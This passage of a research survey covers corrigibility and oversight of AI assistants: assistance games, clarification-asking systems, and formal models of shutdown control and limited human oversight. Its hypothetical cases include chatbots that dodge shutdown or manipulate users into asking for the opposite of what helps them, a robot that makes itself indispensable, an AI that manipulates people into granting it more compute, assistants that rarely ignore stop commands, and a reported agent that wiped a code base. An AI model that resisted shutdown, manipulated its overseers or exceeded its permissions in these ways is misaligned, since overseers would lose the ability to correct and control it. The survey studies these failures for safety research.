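The imitator predicted individual moves best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The combined model came close to people on both measures. Assistants trained with it worked best with the other simulated humans, while those trained with reward maximisers did worst. This result matters beyond Minecraft because much of the theory of assistance games assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, although the experiments tested only one version of that assumption.

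Laidlaw and colleagues formally define the human's move as depending only on the state and θ, citing the original CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But in the CIRL result, her move can also depend on the assistant's belief, which she must consider to teach it. In practice, the researchers used simulated humans that remember earlier moves, because these predicted people better. The simulated human stays fixed while the assistant trains, so AssistanceZero searches for a best response to her rather than an optimal pair of policies.

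### Imitation baselines and a test with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also built assistants modelled on common ways of training AI systems. The first learned to predict a human builder's next move from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, much as a code-completion tool learns to predict what a programmer will type. The second started from the first and learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of chatbot training that usually comes before RLHF.

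Working alone, the combined simulated human placed or broke 245 blocks. These assistants reduced that number to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it by 27%, to 179, and built about 26% of the house. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers chose. The researchers did not test full RLHF, partly because it is hard for a rater to judge a single small action, such as a step to the left. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

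Sixteen people then took part in a study in which each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

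Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It also dug out a foundation after watching a player outline it, and finished a roof after seeing how the player had begun it. The assistant responded to corrections without an explicit rule for doing so, because a broken block is evidence about θ and the assistant gets more reward when its belief about θ is accurate.

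These corrections don't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The game has no off switch, and the assistant has no reason to resist the corrections, since leaving a wrong block in place earns no reward.

### Assistance games in conversation

*Assistance with large language models*, an early attempt to bring the framework to chatbots, considers a system that can ask one clarifying question before it answers, and argues that being helpful requires this kind of exchange. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a more ambitious plan, in which messages are the actions and θ is a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from fooling the human. *Quantifying the Utility of User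 Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for training, with simulated users whose goals come from real chat logs. It points out that the simulator can differ from reality, because the user is the environment in which the assistant learns.

People often work out what they want as they talk, so a fixed list of goals doesn't suit conversation. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it must contain no dairy. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore replace θ with a set of plain-language goals that can change during the conversation. Their system uses a language model to propose sets of goals, compare them in pairs and discard the unlikely ones.

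Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only a third of the time, no better than the other methods. Ranking hypotheses was easier than generating the right one. An assistant whose candidates leave out the right goal has the same problem as Carey's robot with a prior that excludes the truth. Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method is optimal or that its beliefs converge.

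The strongest results so far come from a system called REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built by prompting existing language models without further training. It works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The weighted list is the assistant's belief.
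2. For each candidate question, the model simulates how users with these different intentions would answer.
3. It estimates how good its response would be after each answer, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and replying.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than responding at once.

The calculation also allows for users who can correct a bad response. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and having the user answer a question or make a correction subtracts 0.1. If the first response is final, responding at once is worth 0.5 and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct the assistant, responding at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should not ask.

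Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on household tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When the first answer to a factual question was final, methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with one model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, only REVOIR needed less clarification in total (questions plus corrections) when users could correct its answers.

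| Household assistant | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
| REVOIR without example users | 50–52% |
| REVOIR with example users | 56–59% |

With example users, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. But language models simulated the users in both tests, and people checked only samples of these users' decisions and of the grading. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

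*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring goals from explicit feedback. The assistant learns to make suggestions that increase the programmer's influence over what happens next, and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a test with real users, participants preferred it to a baseline 78% of the time.

### From optimal play to trained systems

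The off-switch theorem and related results assume that the assistant's payoff is the human's true reward, that its belief about θ is correct, and that it plays optimally given that belief and the human's policy. The systems in this section meet these conditions only in part:

| | AssistanceZero | REVOIR | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | True reward during training, because the simulator knows the house | A language model's estimate of how well a response suits each possible intention | Not known to be the user's reward |
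| Belief about θ | Learned probabilities for each cell | A short weighted list in plain language | No explicit belief known |
| Strategy | Approximate best response to a simulated human | Best option found by looking one question ahead | No known relation to optimal play |

Nobody has shown that a deployed language model holds an explicit belief over θ or shares the human's payoff. RLHF, for example, trains a model towards what evaluators approve of, which may not be what they want. Before applying theorems about optimal policy pairs to such a model, someone would therefore have to show that it meets the theorems' assumptions, or that the results still hold when it meets them only approximately.

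Two observations in the REVOIR paper suggest caution. Ordinary reasoning models asked few questions about ambiguous requests, and almost none above a low setting of reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also cite a 2025 press report about an AI agent that wiped a company's code base during a test run. The off-switch game implies that an assistant that shared its user's payoff and had any serious doubt about such a step would normally ask first. Neither observation shows whether the fault lay in the system's objective, its estimate of what the user wanted or its planning.

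Even when trained on a correct assistance game, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible average reward and still behave badly in rare situations. Suppose that a command to stop matters in one task out of 10,000, and that ignoring it then reduces the user's reward by 6. An assistant that always ignores the command loses only 0.0006 per task on average, which is too little to detect in the averages from these experiments. The learning guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also concern total reward, so they don't rule out such an assistant. Researchers would have to test a trained assistant in situations where the command matters to find out whether it defers.

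## Oversight models that do not rely on learning preferences

In an assistance game, the assistant has a reason to defer only while it is unsure what the human wants. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a human in charge even when the assistant is certain of its goal. They specify how the assistant must respond to an order to stop, or they reward it for asking. Such an assistant needs to learn little from the human beyond "yes" or "stop". But the human can give the right answer only if she knows enough about what the assistant is going to do, so these models depend heavily on what she can see.

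### What staying in control requires

Carey and Everitt illustrate the problem with a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Conversation is good for some users and bad for others. The chatbot can avoid shutdown by steering the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or by ignoring the request, for example by opening a new chat window. In their model, the system acts, the human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the system acts again. The human can follow any rule, rational or not. The system may also be unable to shut down completely, for example because it has started other programs that keep running.

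They define three conditions for control:

- Obedience: if the human asked the system to shut down, it certainly would. This covers requests she never makes, so a robot with a disconnected off switch is not obedient, even if it has persuaded its owner never to touch the switch.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever that has the higher expected value, given what she can observe and how the system really behaves.
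- Caution: shutting the system down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of 0.

Caution is meant to stop a system from making itself indispensable. Suppose a kitchen robot rewires the freezer so that it runs only while the robot is on. Leaving the robot on is now worth −5 to its owner, and switching it off is worth −8 because the food spoils. A vigilant owner therefore leaves the robot on and loses 5, even though the robot has disobeyed no order.

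A system is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system never has a negative expected value for the human. Because she is vigilant, she asks for shutdown whenever it would be better for her, and the obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Her expected value is therefore at least what she would get from shutting the system down every time, which is 0 or more because the system is cautious.

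Shutdown alignment is a different property. A shutdown-aligned system shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. One of Carey and Everitt's chatbots has this property without being instructable. It manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they ask:

| Conversation is | An honest chatbot's user asks it to | It | A manipulative chatbot's user asks it to | It |
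|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the user | Continue | Continues | Stop | Continues |
| Bad for the user | Stop | Stops | Continue | Stops |

If conversation is worth 1 to half of the users and −1 to the rest, both chatbots are worth 0.5 on average. But if the manipulation fails on one user in ten, those users ask for what they need and get the opposite, and the manipulative chatbot's average falls to 0.4.

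Benefiting people is therefore not the same as leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt formalise human control as non-obstruction and show that a shutdown instructable system preserves it. But such a system may still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still choose to leave it on. Their definition concerns only what the system does, whereas Soares and colleagues also ruled out attempts to manipulate. A definition based on behaviour is easier to test because it doesn't require looking inside the system for its intentions.

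Vigilance takes the human's information as given. A human who knows nothing can still be vigilant, for example by always asking for shutdown. In the bean example, an owner who cannot tell whether the beans are stolen is vigilant if she approves the plan, which is worth 1.0 on average, while an owner who can tell gets 2.8. The guarantee of at least 0 holds for both owners, so it does not ensure that the human is well informed.

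Vigilance does require her to act on the correct probabilities. If 70% of such beans were stolen and she believed the figure was 30%, she would approve a plan worth −3.0. The definition makes the system responsible for preventing this but does not specify how. An earlier design called causal indifference prepares a system for every instruction without giving it a reason to influence which one it receives. Carey and Everitt point out that this design also gives the system no reason to inform the human properly. Their own algorithm relies on vigilance and caution, so its usefulness depends on whether a machine can approximate them.

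### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the assistant a direct reason to ask. Its objective is a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights chosen so that no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. These weights would work for the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, in which both sides hold private information:

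| Priority | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 24 |
| Access to the switch | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 13 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 12 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be met | 11 |
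| Task | The human's payoff, between −5 and 5 | 1 |

If α₁ to α₅ are the weights and B is the largest possible task payoff, the condition for deference is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Here the right-hand side is 12 + 5.5 + 5 = 22.5, so a weight of 24 is enough. The example assumes that the impact penalty is always either 0 or 1. If it could be as small as 0.01, low impact would need a weight above 1,000, and higher priorities would need even larger weights.

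In the original file game, the assistant's best move was to run legacy code without asking. With Nayebi's weights, doing so still gains 1.5 on the task compared with waiting, but it loses 48 on deference, so the assistant waits. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells no lies and has the least possible impact, whatever each player can see and however often the human makes mistakes. The theorem is about whether the assistant asks, because the rules of the game then enforce the human's answer and the assistant never has to decide whether to obey.

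Always waiting lowers the average payoff in that game unless the assistant also tells the human which type of code it has. But silence counts as truthful, so only the task utility, which ranks last, gives the assistant a reason to tell her. If one message has a lower impact than all the others, the assistant must send it, however little information it contains. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information. In a 2026 workshop version, he says that the impact penalty blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. The penalty does so only if the chosen goals are sensitive to those outcomes.

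An assistant with these values can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the plan is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The assistant always asks for approval, but the human approves everything and so ends up with −2. To guarantee that she doesn't lose on average, Nayebi uses vigilance and caution, which he takes from Carey and Everitt. He describes vigilance as a mild assumption, but it is the one that requires her to recognise a bad plan.

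### Learned values and repeated rounds

A real system would have to learn these utilities, and it would plan imperfectly. Nayebi defines a failure as acting or switching off without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact. In one round, the probability of failure is at most

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The Δs are the margins by which the weights exceed the minimum required for the proof, and are 3, 3 and 1 for the weights in the table. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best one by 0.02 and its learned objective is never wrong by more than 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 10%.

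The theorem needs a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. Suppose the learned deference term is perfect except in one rare situation, where it gives acting alone the score for waiting. The largest error is then 48, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, even though the average error is tiny. Machine learning usually controls average error, and the rare situations may be the ones in which someone needs to stop the system.

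Over many rounds, the assistant can also create other agents, which inherit its values. Later rounds carry rewards, including the reward for asking, so an assistant that valued them enough could break a rule now to earn more later. Nayebi's proof prevents this by making each margin larger than anything the later rounds could add. Nayebi calculates that this requires a discount factor γ below 1/3 even in the best case, and proposes clipping the rewards if γ is higher.

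The proof requires a stricter limit, with γ below 1/9. The margin for low impact is smaller than α₄, while the four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄, so the proof's condition implies 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1. A payoff in the next round would therefore count for less than a ninth of the same payoff now. The bound on failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round. As stated, Nayebi's condition for net benefit over many rounds is even stricter and holds only if every safe round earns the highest possible payoff and the assistant makes no errors.

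Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the assistant's values. He proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and behaves well unless the program finishes, at which point it misbehaves. An algorithm that could always recognise dangerous agents could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. People can still verify particular agents, such as one that can only brew coffee. Nayebi also argues that checking any agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, though a check that relies on sampled runs can miss a failure that occurs in one run in a billion.

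### What the designer still has to get right

Unlike an assistance game, this design relies on a correct deference term, rather than a correct reward, to make the robot defer. In Carey's 2017 counterexample, a wrong sign in the reward made a robot ignore its owner. With the same mistake in Nayebi's task utility, the robot would propose a bad plan but still wait for an answer. A wrong sign in the deference term, however, would make it avoid asking.

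To specify the safety terms, the designer also has to say which actions count as waiting, predict whether the switch would work, and define what each sentence means so that the assistant can check whether it is true. The impact term requires a list of goals and a prediction of what would happen if the assistant did nothing. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability of a stop signal and truthfulness by tests of factual accuracy. The workshop version is more cautious and says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

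Nayebi proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where it could replace its reward with a larger constant. In the workshop version, he says that the gaps between the weights in his weighted sum avoid this problem. But the weighted sum is also a single number, so an agent that cared only about the number it received would still replace the sum with a larger one if it could. The design therefore needs to protect the values themselves from changes. Nayebi proposes fixing them in advance and adding "values unchanged" to the goals in the impact term.

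### Deciding when to ask and when to look

Nayebi's assistant asks before every action. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, studies where limited human attention should go. It adds a simple layer of control to a trained system that nobody can modify. At each step, the system proposes an action. The assistant chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses at the same moment whether to trust or oversee. She can block or replace the proposal only if the assistant asks and she oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

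The model is aimed at what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, where people trust a system too much or it makes too many decisions for them to check. It does not cover a system that works against its overseers. In their experiments, both players receive the reward

R = −λ × [an unsafe action goes ahead] − c_ask × [the assistant asks] − c_over × [she oversees]

Each bracket is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In one experiment, λ was 50 and both costs were 0.1. If the proposed action is unsafe and overseeing would prevent it, the payoffs for that step are:

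| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| The assistant asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best result requires the assistant to ask and the human to oversee, and neither effort is useful without the other. The assistant always acting and the human always trusting it is therefore also an equilibrium, even when the next step leads into lava. Overman and Bayati prove that some safe pair of policies uses the least possible oversight, and that neither player can reduce it further alone without making the pair unsafe. They also guarantee that learning converges, but not which equilibrium the players will reach. With these numbers, the bad equilibrium is easy to escape, because asking is worthwhile as soon as the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time.

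### When more autonomy is safe for the human

The paper's main theorem also covers players with different rewards, provided they are playing a potential game. In such a game, each player's value consists of a shared part and a private part that the player's own choices cannot change. The human's value is

V_H = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_H(π_A)

where π_A and π_H are the two policies, Φ is the shared part, and U_H depends only on what the assistant does. The ask-burden assumption is that U_H never falls when the assistant switches from asking to acting in some state. The local alignment theorem then states that if such a switch does not lower the assistant's value, it does not lower hers. The assistant's private part stays the same when it changes its own policy, so Φ cannot have fallen. By assumption, U_H has not fallen either.

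Suppose the bean buyer's plan is worth 1.0 on average to both players, overseeing always shuts it down for a payoff of 0, and the owner oversees half the time. These are the expected values:

| | Assistant | Owner, if a question costs her 0.1 | Owner, if being asked is worth 0.8 to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| It acts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The assistant gains 0.5 by no longer asking. If questions are a nuisance to the owner, the assumption holds and she gains 0.6. If she values being asked, perhaps because it keeps her informed about her kitchen, the assumption fails and she loses 0.3. She would lose nothing if being asked were worth 0.5 or less to her, so the assumption is stricter than necessary here.

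Overman and Bayati say that the theorem also covers versions of this shutdown game in which the plan is worth more to the human than to the assistant. That cannot be right for a single round, because Φ must return to its starting value when the players change their choices one at a time through all four outcomes and back to the first. It does so only if both players value the plan equally.

The easiest way to meet the theorem's conditions is to give both players the same reward, as in the experiments. The theorem then reduces to the fact that what is good for one player is good for the other. If each player also has a private reward of up to κ per step, the human's loss from a switch that benefits the assistant is at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 4, which is 40 times the penalty for asking a question in the lava experiment.

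### Lava and smart locks

The lava experiment used a grid of 120 squares, modelled on the grid used for inverse reward design. The experimenters trained a system to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on the paths. The simulated overseer knew which moves were safe but not where the goal was, so she replaced a bad move with a random safe one. The system and the overseer learned separately. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps on which each player intervened fell from about half to 28%.

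A second experiment used 144 tasks for AI agents with access to tools such as email and payment services. In one task, the user asks the agent to give smart-lock access to everyone she invited to a party that starts at 8 pm. She doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when access should end. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3 from the task's value. Doing both at just the two doubtful steps gives an average value of about 21, compared with −18 for doing both at every step and −32 for never doing either.

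Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one as the assistant and one as the human. Training raised the share of risky steps at which both intervened from about 85% to about 99%, and lowered the share of safe steps from 40–50% to under 4%, so much of what they learned was when not to intervene. No people took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

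The experiment also made risks easy to notice. Another language model had built the tasks from a benchmark that already listed the dangers. For example, at the step where the agent sets the access period, both players read in the description that the user gave no end time. If both players intervened, the step was always safe, so the overseer could not make a mistake once she was looking. A real overseer has to decide whether to look before she knows that the assistant is asking. If she read only "set access period", she might see no reason to look.
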